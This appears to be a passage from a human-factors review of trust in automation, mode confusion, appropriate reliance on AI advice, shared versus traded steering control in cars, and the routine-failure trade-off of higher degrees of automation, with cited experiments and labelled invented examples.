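There is good evidence that people reject automation they would be better off using. Patton cites several experiments in which people working with an automated aid were less accurate than the aid alone, because they failed to recognise when it was right. This comparison is a stronger sign of a problem than a low trust rating, because it measures how much accuracy operators lose by rejecting the aid.

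### Too much trust

Over-trust is the opposite error: people trust automation to do more than it can. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew did not intervene before it ran aground.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied how such failures of monitoring arise. Their participants monitored highly reliable automation while doing other tasks, and they were poor at noticing when it failed. By contrast, participants in an experiment by Thackray and Touchstone (1989) only had to monitor the automation, and they detected almost all its failures. Later experiments tested whether inexperienced participants or unrealistically frequent failures explained the 1993 result. One used highly experienced pilots and another used infrequent failures, and both found the same problem.

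To show that an operator trusts the automation too much, an evaluator must show that the operator checks it less often than the risk warrants, given the time checking takes from other work. A missed failure does not prove this. Lee and See cite Moray's argument that constant checking is wasteful when failures are rare and the operator has other work. Someone who checks a gauge every ten minutes may be checking often enough and still miss a fault that lasts five minutes.

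Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) used a questionnaire to measure people's potential for complacency about automation, and the result was the opposite of what was expected. When the automation's reliability was constant, participants with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures, while those with low scores detected only 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances, though this remains to be tested.

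### Measuring calibration case by case

The obvious way to measure calibration is to compare how often operators follow the automation with how often it is right. If an aid is right 80% of the time and they follow it 80% of the time, their reliance seems to match its reliability. But the match can hide a serious problem. In this invented example, two operators each make 100 yes-or-no decisions with the same aid:

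| | Amira | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct advice followed, out of 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 20 | 0 | 16 |
| All advice followed, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Correct final decisions | 100 | 68 |

Amira and Ben follow advice equally often overall, but Amira can tell good advice from bad, while Ben follows four-fifths of it whether it is right or wrong. Ben would have done better to follow all of it. Because their overall rates of reliance don't show this difference, an evaluator has to look at correct and wrong advice separately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to be able to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act on the distinction.

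Agreement with the advice has a further weakness as a measure, because an operator who would have given the same answer anyway has not relied on it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) solves this by counting only the cases in which people at first disagreed with the AI. A test along those lines would go as follows:

1. Choose cases with known correct answers, in the same mixture of easy and hard situations as the real job.
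2. Ask the operator for an answer before showing the automation's advice.
3. Show the advice and record the final answer.
4. Among the cases where the first answer differed from the advice, calculate how often the operator accepted correct advice and how often they accepted wrong advice.

Asking people for an answer before showing them the advice may change their behaviour, since people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up. *Beyond AI advice* estimates reliance by comparing people who see the advice with a control group who do not. If 40% of the control group disagree with the advice on a case, but only 10% of the group who see it do, the advice appears to have changed the answers of 30 of every 40 people who would otherwise have disagreed, or 75%. This method doesn't require a first answer, but it can't show which individual operators relied too much on the advice.

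Lane centring steers instead of giving advice, so the driver has no answer to accept or reject. The evaluator can instead compare how much drivers use it in each situation with how well it performs there. A driver who has it on for 60% of his motorway driving and 60% of his driving through roadworks is not distinguishing between them. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in what the automation can do. They also recommend checking whether trust differs between functions and modes, and whether it changes with circumstances. A driver may be right to trust a car's speed control but wrong to trust its steering, and a single question about "the system" would not reveal that.

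Questionnaires can't replace these measurements. Patton averaged published correlations between people's trust ratings and their use of automation, or their agreement with it, and obtained only 0.15, which means that differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in behaviour. The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. People who trusted the automation more also monitored it less, and this correlation was somewhat stronger (−0.31), but it comes from only a few small samples.

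Trust predicts little in Patton's review. Lee's model accounted for most of the variation in use, but it also included self-confidence and each person's general bias, and it followed the same people over time. For example, one operator's trust might rise from 4 to 6 as her use of the automation rises from 70% to 90%, while another's trust rises from 7 to 9 and his use from 20% to 40%. Each person's use rises with their trust, yet the one with less trust uses the automation more. A trust questionnaire can therefore help explain why an operator's reliance changed, but it can't show how much that operator relies on the automation or whether they should.

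### Recent experiments with AI advice

The same people can trust AI advice too little and too much in the same task. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people who answered questions with help from AI systems. The teams missed 3.9% of the opportunities for the AI to help them, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. These percentages have different bases, so they do not show which mistake was more common. For example, if teams were right at first on 800 questions and the AI could have helped them on 100 others, they would have missed its help about 4 times and been misled about 14 times.

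Low averages can also hide situations in which misplaced reliance is common. When two AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams gave up correct answers more than 10% of the time. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time.

Agreement was also persuasive in an experiment on used-car prices. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, gave 240 people advice from an AI that used photographs and technical specifications, and measured their responses to correct and wrong advice separately. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source. Seeing the two conclusions made people follow the advice more when the conclusions agreed, whether the advice was correct or wrong, but did not change their decisions when the conclusions disagreed. The experimenters had chosen cases so that the AI was right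 75% of the time whether or not its conclusions agreed, so agreement did not indicate accuracy. An evaluator who measured only how much correct advice people accepted would have mistaken the effect of agreement for an improvement.

Over-reliance can be much more severe in other circumstances. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could answer questions or decline to. Access to AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with the advice answered more questions than people without it, got fewer right, and were more confident. Paying people for accuracy partly corrected this. The experimenters chose an unusually bad adviser, so the results do not show how often people follow wrong advice in ordinary use, but they do show that over-reliance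 can persist when an aid performs poorly.

### How confusion and misplaced trust affect each other

An automation surprise may lower trust even when the automation has done what its designers intended. A pilot who does not know about altitude capture may see the aircraft climb past the altitude he has just set and conclude that the autopilot is unreliable. Lee and See report that automation can lose an operator's trust when it behaves differently from what he expects, even if it performs well. The finding that unpredictable faults damage trust more than constant ones is also consistent with this, since a mode change that the pilot does not understand will look to him like an unpredictable fault. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns faults and broken expectations in general. A direct test would stage mode changes and measure trust before and after them.

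The drop in trust can be useful if the pilot had assumed that the autopilot would always level off at the altitude he set, because the surprise may bring his trust closer to what the autopilot deserves. The drop is harmful if he stops using functions that work well.

Low trust may in turn cause more mode confusion, because a wary operator who keeps switching the automation on and off has more mode changes to keep track of. Feldhütter and colleagues found that a second level of automation led to more mode errors, which gives this some support. Patton also cites research by Sauer and Chavaillaz (2018), who found that operators who changed the level of automation more often usually performed worse. But those operators may have changed levels more often because they were struggling, so this does not show that the changes caused the poor performance.

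More switching does not necessarily mean more confusion overall. In an invented example, drivers mistake the mode after 1% of the changes they make with the button. Changes that the automation makes by itself, or after a nudge of the wheel, cause another 0.70 errors for each hour it is on. A steady user who leaves it on all the time and presses the button twice an hour makes 0.72 errors an hour. A wary user who has it on half the time and presses the button twelve times an hour makes 0.47.

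| | Steady user | Wary user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors per hour after button presses | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Errors per hour after other changes | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Errors per hour of driving | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Errors per hour with the automation on | 0.72 | 0.94 |

The wary user makes fewer errors in total because he uses the automation less, but he makes more errors per hour of use. If he also gets less practice and is twice as likely to mistake each mode change, his errors rise to 0.94 per hour of driving, which is more than the steady user makes. Whether intermittent use makes confusion more common therefore depends on how many of the mode changes the operator commands and how much practice he loses.

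Distrust can also protect operators from mode confusion. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, and checking the display more often gives an operator more chances to notice a mode change. Someone who trusts the automation too much may look less often and stay mistaken about the mode for longer. The evidence that distrust increases monitoring is fairly consistent, but whether the extra monitoring helps operators notice mode changes depends on where they look and how clearly the display shows the changes.

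Because these effects can work in opposite directions, an evaluator should measure them in the same sessions. If the evaluator logs each surprise, each mode error, and each time the operator switches the automation on or off, they can check whether people use the automation less after a surprise and whether frequent switchers make more mode errors per hour of use. Asking operators why they switched the automation off, soon after they do it, helps separate those who distrust it from those who had a good reason to take over.

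## Reducing both costs without giving up the automation

An evaluator should count against automation only the mode confusion and misplaced trust that remain after reasonable redesign. If a nudge of the wheel silently cancels lane centring and drivers often miss it, a chime might prevent most of the errors at little cost. But the evaluator should credit a remedy only if it addresses the cause, the maker will build it, and tests with real operators show that it works.

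### Fewer modes and fewer unexpected changes

The most direct remedy for mode confusion is to have fewer modes. In its *Human Factors Design Standard*, the FAA recommends keeping the number of modes to a minimum because each extra mode adds flexibility but also gives users more to remember and more chances to make a mistake. Feldhütter and colleagues found that people made more mode errors with two levels of automation than with one, which supports this recommendation, although they did not test removing a mode from a system people already knew.

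Removing a mode can also cause disuse. If a carmaker drops the mode that controls only speed, a driver who trusts the speed control but not the automated steering will probably leave both off.

Designers can sometimes remove a mode change and keep both modes. ProPILOT Assist stays on when the driver adjusts the steering, so avoiding a pothole doesn't cancel it. But a driver who wants to take over may find the car still steering.

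The modes that remain should follow consistent rules. In *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, Kim (2024) asked drivers what they expected a car to do after they intervened. In some situations, drivers' expectations were divided over which parts of the driving they and the car would then be doing. Kim recommends consistent and predictable rules, which people can at least learn. The FAA describes a new air traffic control system whose original version used different mouse controls and status codes at its full-service and emergency levels. Controllers would have had to learn both sets and use the less familiar one in an emergency. A human factors team recommended making them the same.

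### Showing the mode and announcing changes

The FAA says that automation should, at a minimum, keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output. It should also report when it fails or degrades, warn users who select a potentially unsafe mode, and let them override it. The FAA uses "should" for all of these but says that failures "shall" be unambiguously obvious. It is therefore stricter about failures than about mode changes, even though a mode change can be just as dangerous as a failure. These rules come from the 2003 edition of the standard, so anyone who has to comply with it should check for a later edition.

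Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, recommend a display that shows the current mode, how the automation works in that mode, what its goals are, and what would make it switch to another. When the mode changes, the system should notify the user clearly, keep the new mode permanently visible, and avoid instability or unintended behaviour during the switch.

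In the Asiana accident, such a display would have shown the pilots more than the name of the autothrottle's mode, "hold". It would also have shown that the autothrottle was not controlling speed and what would make it start again.

Jalaeian and colleagues drew their fourteen heuristics from a review of 120 articles and revised them after feedback from 21 practitioners in two groups. They write that the heuristics still need empirical evaluation. A designer can use them to check what a display leaves out, but they are not evidence that operators will notice what it includes. The Boeing researchers found that pilots missed 30–40% of mode changes despite a green box around each new label, which suggests that many operators will miss information even when it is displayed.

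Sound can alert an operator who is looking elsewhere, and Jalaeian and colleagues recommend using different senses so that one signal doesn't mask another. But some drivers in the road studies missed a disengagement even when it came with a sound. Designers also have to decide which changes should trigger a sound.

The invented freeze test described earlier had nine mode changes an hour: six button presses, two nudges of the wheel and one loss of the lane markings. Suppose a chime cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.5% for button presses, and from 20–30% to 5% for the other changes.

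| When the chime sounds | Chimes per hour | Expected errors per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0 | 0.76 |
| After nudges and lost lane markings | 3 | 0.21 |
| After every change | 9 | 0.18 |

The first three chimes prevent 0.55 errors an hour. The other six together prevent only 0.03, because they mostly signal what the driver has just done. They may also lead her to ignore the chime, which could raise the error rate again.

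Jalaeian and colleagues rank displays by how forcefully they intervene, from showing information neutrally, to highlighting it, to interrupting the user, to taking control. They advise designers to use force sparingly, because a forceful but misleading interruption can make people perform much worse.

### Telling operators what the automation can and cannot do

Training operators and telling them about the system's limits can correct both wrong mental models and misplaced trust. The FAA requires training on the transition from automated to conventional operation, and recommends teaching users when the automation works well and when it may be unreliable. It also recommends telling them that false alarms are inevitable when the hazard is rare. This might stop operators from taking every false alarm as a sign that the system is broken, but only better sensors or a less sensitive setting would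 reduce the number of interruptions.

What people remember depends on emphasis as well as content. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, randomly assigned people to one of six introductions to a Level 2 system. The introductions emphasised either the system's capabilities or its limitations, and came as a printed guide, a video or a demonstration on the road. Everyone then drove a car with the system on a freeway for about 35 minutes.

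Both versions contained the same basic safety information, and nearly all participants understood that they had to pay attention all the time. But those whose introduction emphasised capabilities tended to be more confident in the system and more willing to do distracting or risky things while using it. These differences often persisted after an uneventful half-hour drive on a freeway, and in some cases people became more confident that the car could handle situations beyond its abilities.

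Participants who received the demonstration found their training more useful than the others did, and they kept their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals for longer. But they were also the least likely to respond promptly when the car unexpectedly handed back control, which an evaluator would have missed by asking only whether people liked the training. A demonstration might therefore help drivers who leave a good system off because they doubt it, but harm those who already trust it too much.

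Overstating what a system can do may not secure lasting trust. Singer and Jenness describe a study by Beggiato and Krems (2013), who gave each of 51 people a description of adaptive cruise control that was accurate, omitted its problems, or added problems it did not have. Over three simulated drives in six weeks, trust grew in the groups that read the accurate or overly negative description. It fell in the group that wasn't told about the problems, which ended with the lowest trust.

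Drivers can also forget accurate information. In a later road study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015), fifteen people drove the same route ten times over two months. They tended to forget limitations they had learned about in training but never encountered. Drivers are therefore least likely to remember the rarest limitations, which may also be the most dangerous, after a single briefing. Practising them in a simulator or repeating the warning when conditions change might help, though the study did not test either.

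### Trading control or sharing it

In most partial automation, either the car or the driver steers, but in shared control both steer at the same time. A motor pushes the steering wheel towards the car's planned path, and the driver can follow or resist this force without switching the system off. Engineers call this haptic shared control because the driver feels what the automation is doing.

de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, set out a debate that they had held in front of students in Delft over ten years. Abbink argues that mode confusion, misuse and disuse come from the decision to trade control, and not from automation itself. A driver who always feels the automation through the wheel should notice when it is struggling and learn how far to trust it. He cites a simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues (2008) in which the automation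 failed silently just before a curve. Drivers sharing control stayed on the road, while those who had handed it over all ran off. Abbink would accept trading once carmakers take responsibility for what happens while the automation is on.

De Winter replies that shared control can also cause mode confusion. The force may be too weak to feel when the car is already on course or the driver is holding the wheel lightly, so drivers can't reliably tell by feel whether the system is on. He counts Volvo's Pilot Assist as shared control, and points out that it needs status lights and warnings to keep hands on the wheel. The drivers in Gothenburg who switched Level 2 off by accident were using Pilot Assist, which supports his point. The driver and the car can also push in opposite directions, for example when only one of them is steering into another lane.

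He adds that the benefits in ordinary driving are small. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road averaged 7.4 centimetres from the lane centre with shared control and 8.7 centimetres without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which may have cancelled out some of the safety benefit.

De Winter's strongest evidence concerns emergencies. In a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues (2020), a car steered around a pedestrian alone or together with the driver. De Winter used the results to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies, assuming that the automation steers correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. He expects 10 collisions if the car steers alone, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak guidance. Shared guidance leads to more collisions because drivers sometimes resist the correct manoeuvre.

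These results are compatible with those of Flemisch and colleagues, whose drivers faced an automation failure, because De Winter's estimate assumes that failures are rare and that the automation performs the manoeuvre better than the driver. Shared control looks better when the driver has to catch the automation's mistakes, and traded control when the automation has to compensate for driver error.

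Petermeijer proposes choosing between trading and sharing control between driver and car according to how complex the surroundings are. He favours trading control in simple, structured places where the car can give early notice or bring itself to safety, and sharing it where the automation's limits are unclear and things change fast. This is plausible, but the performance curves he draws to illustrate it are hypothetical. He also warns that little evidence supports Abbink's claim that physical involvement keeps drivers mentally engaged, since a driver could hold the wheel while thinking about something else.

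A newer experiment, reported in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), tests part of Abbink's case. It put 24 people in a driving simulator on a two-way rural road. The car held 50 km/h, and participants had to overtake slower traffic while avoiding oncoming vehicles. Each drove once manually, four times with shared control and four times with traded control. On every automated drive, the car set a course, without warning, that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened.

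With traded control, the automation gave way as soon as the driver turned the wheel with more than a slight force. It began to take over again once the driver had relaxed for a second. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
| --- | --- |
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 shorter |
| Driver's greatest steering force | 0.57 lower |
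| Shortest time to collision | 0.35 longer |
| Conflict between the driver's and the car's steering forces | No significant difference |
| Jerkiness of the car's path | No significant difference |

The results favour shared control when automation fails silently, but George and colleagues call them preliminary, and the size of the advantage is uncertain. They detected the driver's reaction from the start of a conflict in steering forces with shared control, but from the transfer of authority with traded control, so some of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement. Their traded mode also took back control without the alerts that a real system might have, and better signalling might have narrowed the gap.

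Participants also seemed to trust the car more with shared control, though this comparison was exploratory and not corrected for the number of tests. The automation followed the same kind of faulty path in both modes and put a motorcyclist in danger on every drive, so its performance didn't justify more trust in one mode than in the other. Participants may have been rating how well they and the car worked together, which would be reasonable given their quicker reactions. Testing whether shared control improves how well people calibrate their trust would require varying the automation's reliability and checking whether trust changes with it.

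### Remedies that work against each other

A remedy for mode confusion can cancel out the workload reduction that justified the automation. Shared control keeps the driver steering, and George and colleagues did not measure workload, so their study cannot show how much of the reduction remains. De Winter and colleagues cite a study in which Pilot Assist increased workload relative to manual driving, and de Winter attributes part of the increase to the system's lights and warnings.

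Extra alerts can also come at a bad time. The FAA recommends that automation not interrupt people during busy or critical moments, but pilots report most of their automation surprises during arrival and approach, when they are busiest. Delaying an alert until the crew is free could make it useless. It may be better to prevent the automation from changing mode by itself during arrival and approach, or to announce the change before those phases begin.

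Too many alerts may lower trust as well as raise workload. A driver who finds the chimes annoying may switch lane centring off, which would eliminate her mode errors but also the reduction in workload. An evaluator who counted only errors per hour of driving would count this as an improvement.

Explanations can have the opposite side effect of raising trust whether or not the system deserves it. In a simulator, Kim compared four displays for a partially automated car that braked or changed lanes when another vehicle merged in front of it. The displays showed either the surrounding traffic alone or the traffic and the car's next manoeuvre, with or without sound. Drivers ranked the display with traffic, manoeuvre and sound highest for trust and acceptance, and perceived the least risk with it, but they still did not trust the car completely in the most critical events.

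That display may have improved drivers' calibration if they had trusted the car less than it deserved, but it would be dangerous if it made them trust a car that often overlooked merging traffic. Körber and colleagues (2018), whose experiment Singer and Jenness describe, gave drivers of a simulated Level 3 car an introduction that either promoted or lowered trust. Drivers in the trust-promoting group looked away from the road more, were less likely to intervene when the car's behaviour was questionable, responded more slowly when they urgently needed to take over, and were more likely to crash.

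An explanation should help people tell when the automation is working well and when it isn't. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend showing what data the automation is using, how confident it is, and when it tends to fail. For lane centring, the display could draw the lane the car is following. A driver in roadworks could then see that the car is following the old markings, even though the car has detected no problem.

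The FAA notes that users may monitor automation less carefully when it is consistently highly reliable. Reliability is still worth improving, but an evaluator should test the system again after an improvement, including how operators respond to the failures that remain.

### When redesign is not enough

A workable rule is to change the level of automation if tests of a redesign show that operators still cannot notice and correct a dangerous mistake in time. Suppose lane centring cancels on a bend and the car will cross the line four seconds later. With a new chime, 95% of drivers steer in time, but the rest take six seconds. If a clearer signal and more practice do not help them, and the car cannot warn them earlier, further work on the display is unlikely to solve the problem. How many late responses are acceptable depends on how often the situation arises and how much harm it could do.

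The same rule applies to trust. Suppose lane centring performs badly in roadworks, but drivers who have learned about its limits still use it there as much as on clear motorways. The design then relies on a distinction that drivers do not make. The level of automation should also change if the remedies work but the automation no longer reduces workload by a worthwhile amount, since the operator then does as much work as before and has an extra machine to supervise.

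The carmaker could lower the level of automation by replacing lane centring with a warning that the car is drifting, or raise it by making the car slow down and stop safely when the driver does not respond. It could also keep the level and restrict where the system works. According to de Winter and colleagues, Mercedes-Benz limited its Level 3 system to certain motorway sections and speeds of up to 60 km/h so that the car could work reliably and give the driver ten seconds' notice to take over.

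For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA recommends that automation only suggest a decision or action. Automatic emergency braking shows why uncertainty matters as well as risk. The stakes are high, but as Petermeijer points out, it is relatively easy to establish that a crash is about to happen and that hard braking is the best response. A driver who had to approve the braking first would probably respond too late.

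## What experiments show about raising the degree of automation

Raising the degree of automation (DOA) usually improves results while the automation works, but it can leave operators less able to cope when it fails. Researchers call this the routine-failure trade-off, or the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, gives the example of a system that helps surgeons keep their bearings during an operation. A higher DOA should let surgeons work faster, more accurately and with less effort as long as the system is reliable, but it should also make failures more damaging.

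### The 2014 meta-analysis

The main evidence for this trade-off is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey. It pooled 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

Within each experiment, they ranked manual work 0 and the automated systems from 1 upwards, by both type and level. None of the 18 experiments compared an earlier type at a higher level with a later type at a lower level, a pair that would have been impossible to rank.

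Onnasch and colleagues also ranked the outcomes. Two conditions tied unless the original experiment had found a statistically significant difference between them. Effect sizes would have been more informative, but few of the experiments reported them.

Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. It is 1 if every step up in automation goes with a step up in the outcome, and −1 if every step up goes with a step down. To calculate it, one takes every possible pair of conditions and counts the pairs in which the two rankings agree (*A*) and disagree (*D*). If *P* pairs differ in degree and *Q* pairs differ in outcome, then

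tau = (A − D) / √(P × Q)

Suppose an experiment compares a low, a medium and a high degree of automation, and people perform significantly better only with the high one. The rankings by degree and by performance agree for two of the three pairs, and the third pair, low and medium, ties on performance. Tau is then 2 / √(3 × 2), or about 0.82. If people also performed significantly better with the medium degree than with the low one, tau would be 1.

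Tau shows how consistently an outcome rises or falls with the degree of automation, but not by how much. A system that saves an hour and one that saves a second can both score 1. A small experiment can score 0 because it had too few participants to detect a real difference.

Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus for each outcome and tested whether the average differed from zero in the direction they expected.

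| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | p-value (one-sided) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | 0.291 | 0.042 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Self-reported workload | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

Here, "fails" means that the automation broke down completely and the operator had to do its task by hand.

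The evidence that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance is much stronger than the evidence that it worsens situation awareness or performance after a failure. Routine performance improved in twelve of the sixteen experiments and worsened in only one. Performance after a failure worsened in five of nine experiments, and situation awareness worsened in five of eleven. Workload fell in six of twelve experiments but rose strongly in two.

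The tests were also one-sided, so they looked only for effects in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would double the p-values, leaving only the improvement in routine performance significant at the usual 5% level. The costs may still be real. Onnasch and colleagues note that they may have underestimated the trends by treating every non-significant difference as a tie.

### A boundary between analysing and deciding

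Onnasch and colleagues then looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. They proposed a critical boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that selects actions. In medicine, a system that diagnoses a patient would be on the analysis side, and a system that recommends a treatment would be on the action side.

Six experiments compared systems on both sides of the boundary. Their average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, compared with 0.509 and −0.337 across all the experiments. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of what is going on, so they are better prepared to take over. This is plausible, since people tend to remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read.

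The figure of −0.90 comes from only two experiments, because the other four did not measure performance after a failure. The same three researchers wrote up both experiments, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. Onnasch and colleagues also looked at other possible influences, including the participants' expertise, the number of tasks and the design of the display, and found no clear effect. When researchers examine several factors after seeing the data, one may stand out by chance.

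An evaluator can reasonably test failures more thoroughly once a system starts selecting actions, but the evidence is too thin to conclude that all systems below that boundary are safe. Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation below which the benefits come without drawbacks, and they doubt simple rules such as "medium degrees are best".

*Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations* recommends a medium stage. In its experiment, 36 people controlled a simulated robotic arm with automation that recommended camera views and helped to steer the arm. Later stages improved performance and lowered workload when the automation was reliable, but caused severe problems when the automation failed. The experiment appears to be one of the 18 in the meta-analysis, which listed it as unpublished, so an evaluator should not count it as separate support.

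### Counting one harm twice, or missing it

The meta-analysis does not measure trust or mode confusion separately. Its measure of situation awareness combines direct tests of what operators know with errors that suggest they have lost track, such as mode errors, failing to notice a problem that the automation missed, and acting on its wrong advice. The average of −0.294 therefore combines loss of mode awareness, other kinds of lost awareness, and possibly the effects of too much trust, without showing how much each contributes.

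The measure of performance after a failure doesn't cover mode confusion either, because an autopilot that changes mode as designed has not failed, even if the pilot misses the change.

The mixture can lead an evaluator to count the same harm twice. Suppose a carmaker tests two degrees of automation with 20 questions, of which 15 are about the road and traffic and five are about the car's mode. These average scores are invented:

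| | Lower degree | Higher degree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Road and traffic questions, out of 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Mode questions, out of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Situation awareness in total, out of 20 | 16 | 14 |

The two-point loss in situation awareness is the same loss as the two-point loss in mode awareness, so an evaluator who lists them as separate drawbacks counts it twice. An evaluator who asks only about the road and traffic finds no loss and approves the higher degree of automation without noticing that drivers no longer know which mode the car is in.

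An evaluator could even count the harm a third time, as poor performance, if a driver who is wrong about the mode steers too late. To avoid this, the evaluator can report awareness of the road and awareness of the automation separately, and count the car's departure from its lane once. The awareness scores then help explain the departure but do not count as further harm.

Evaluators also need to avoid counting over-trust twice, because they may have already counted the errors it causes. Low trust is easier to miss altogether if experimenters tell people to use the automation.

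### The dispute over complex work

Even supporters of levels of automation have doubts about how well the levels predict performance. In 2018, David Kaber, who had run several of the pooled experiments, worried that individual studies produced inconsistent results. He called for more detailed models but wanted to keep the existing ones until better ones existed, partly because designers find them useful.

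Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that a model with little predictive value isn't useful. They doubt that more detail would help, because they suspect the underlying concepts are wrong. They also argue that results from simple laboratory tasks, which students can learn in a few hours, do not carry over to complex work.

Only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Their taus for routine performance were:

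- −0.816 for military personnel who planned drone routes, which was not their area of expertise
- 0 for military personnel who supervised several drones
- 0 for air traffic controllers
- 1 for airline pilots in a flight simulator

These four average 0.046, compared with 0.66 for the twelve student experiments that measured routine performance. Four results that range from −0.816 to 1 are too few and too varied to establish that the benefit disappears in complex work. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect. The meta-analysis therefore contains almost no evidence about whether experts face the trade-off.

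Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether designers can use the levels at all. They quote an American aviation working group that found several airlines had given up policies with rigid levels of automation. Pilots select the autopilot, the automatic thrust and other functions in different combinations that don't form a single order. This is a good argument against describing a whole cockpit with one number, but a weaker one against the trade-off itself, because a designer can still test the trade-off by changing one function and leaving the others alone.

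*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, both manually and with three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system, with eight crews in each condition. In some scenarios a valve failed to close.

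The crews' situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance after failures. Their earlier article lists results from what appears to be the same experiment, with a tau of 1 and a partial eta-squared of 0.30 for situation awareness. The second figure means that the degree of automation accounted for 30% of the variation in scores that the other factors in the analysis did not explain, which is a large effect.

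Wickens and colleagues made five objections:

1. The valve failed, but the procedure system did not. The trade-off concerns failures of the automation itself, and a working aid might well help crews deal with a broken valve.
2. The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failures.
3. The situation awareness test asked which readings were important, and did not ask what the readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
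4. Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference in performance after failures.
5. The crews' own ratings did suggest that higher degrees left them more out of touch with the process, as the trade-off predicts, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.

The objection about the valve is the most serious because it means the experiment did not test the central prediction. The result is still useful to anyone considering a procedure system for a control room. Plant faults are a main reason for having such a system, and a higher degree of support did not measurably harm how crews handled them.

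The objection that there were too few crews is also reasonable. In a simple paired comparison, eight crews would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large, so moderate harm could easily have gone unnoticed. The objection about the awareness test matters for mode confusion too, because a crew can know that the mode is important without knowing which mode is active.

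Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier table gives routine performance a tau of 0, but Wickens and colleagues quote a statement in the later article that the study did not measure it. The 0 therefore can't be taken as evidence that automation brings no benefit in control rooms.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each objection and kept their sceptical conclusion. The two sides disagree more about the burden of proof than about the facts. Wickens and colleagues accept that the lack of real operators in complex settings was an obvious drawback of the meta-analysis, and they say it is an open question whether the trade-off applies there. Jamieson and Skraaning think designers should not rely on the trade-off until someone has demonstrated it in such settings. Both positions imply that evaluators of a complex system should test it with its own operators and make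 the automation itself fail during the test.

### Newer experiments that measure trust

Two experiments from 2025 measured trust at two degrees of automation. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students control simulated air traffic and keep aircraft from getting too close to each other. For half of the students, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to intervene. For the other half, the automation resolved these conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher.

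Over three half-hour scenarios, both versions handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly and missed the same six. Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10.

Students with the lower degree of automation resolved the missed conflicts faster, which agrees with the trade-off. This experiment had far more participants than the control-room study, and in this one the automation itself failed. The two systems fall on opposite sides of the boundary that Onnasch and colleagues proposed, but comparing only two systems can't show where the boundary lies. The students with the lower degree had also been assessing and resolving conflicts throughout, so they may have been faster just because they were in practice.

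Students resolved more of the missed conflicts after their trust rose above their own average, and fewer after their workload or fatigue did. The degree of automation did not change these relationships. The result for trust is surprising, because over-trust should make people less ready to step in. In an earlier study by the same group, people responded more slowly after their trust increased. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the increased trust in that study may have been poorly calibrated. Until someone explains the difference, an evaluator can't use a rise in trust ratings to predict whether operators will cope better or worse with a failure.

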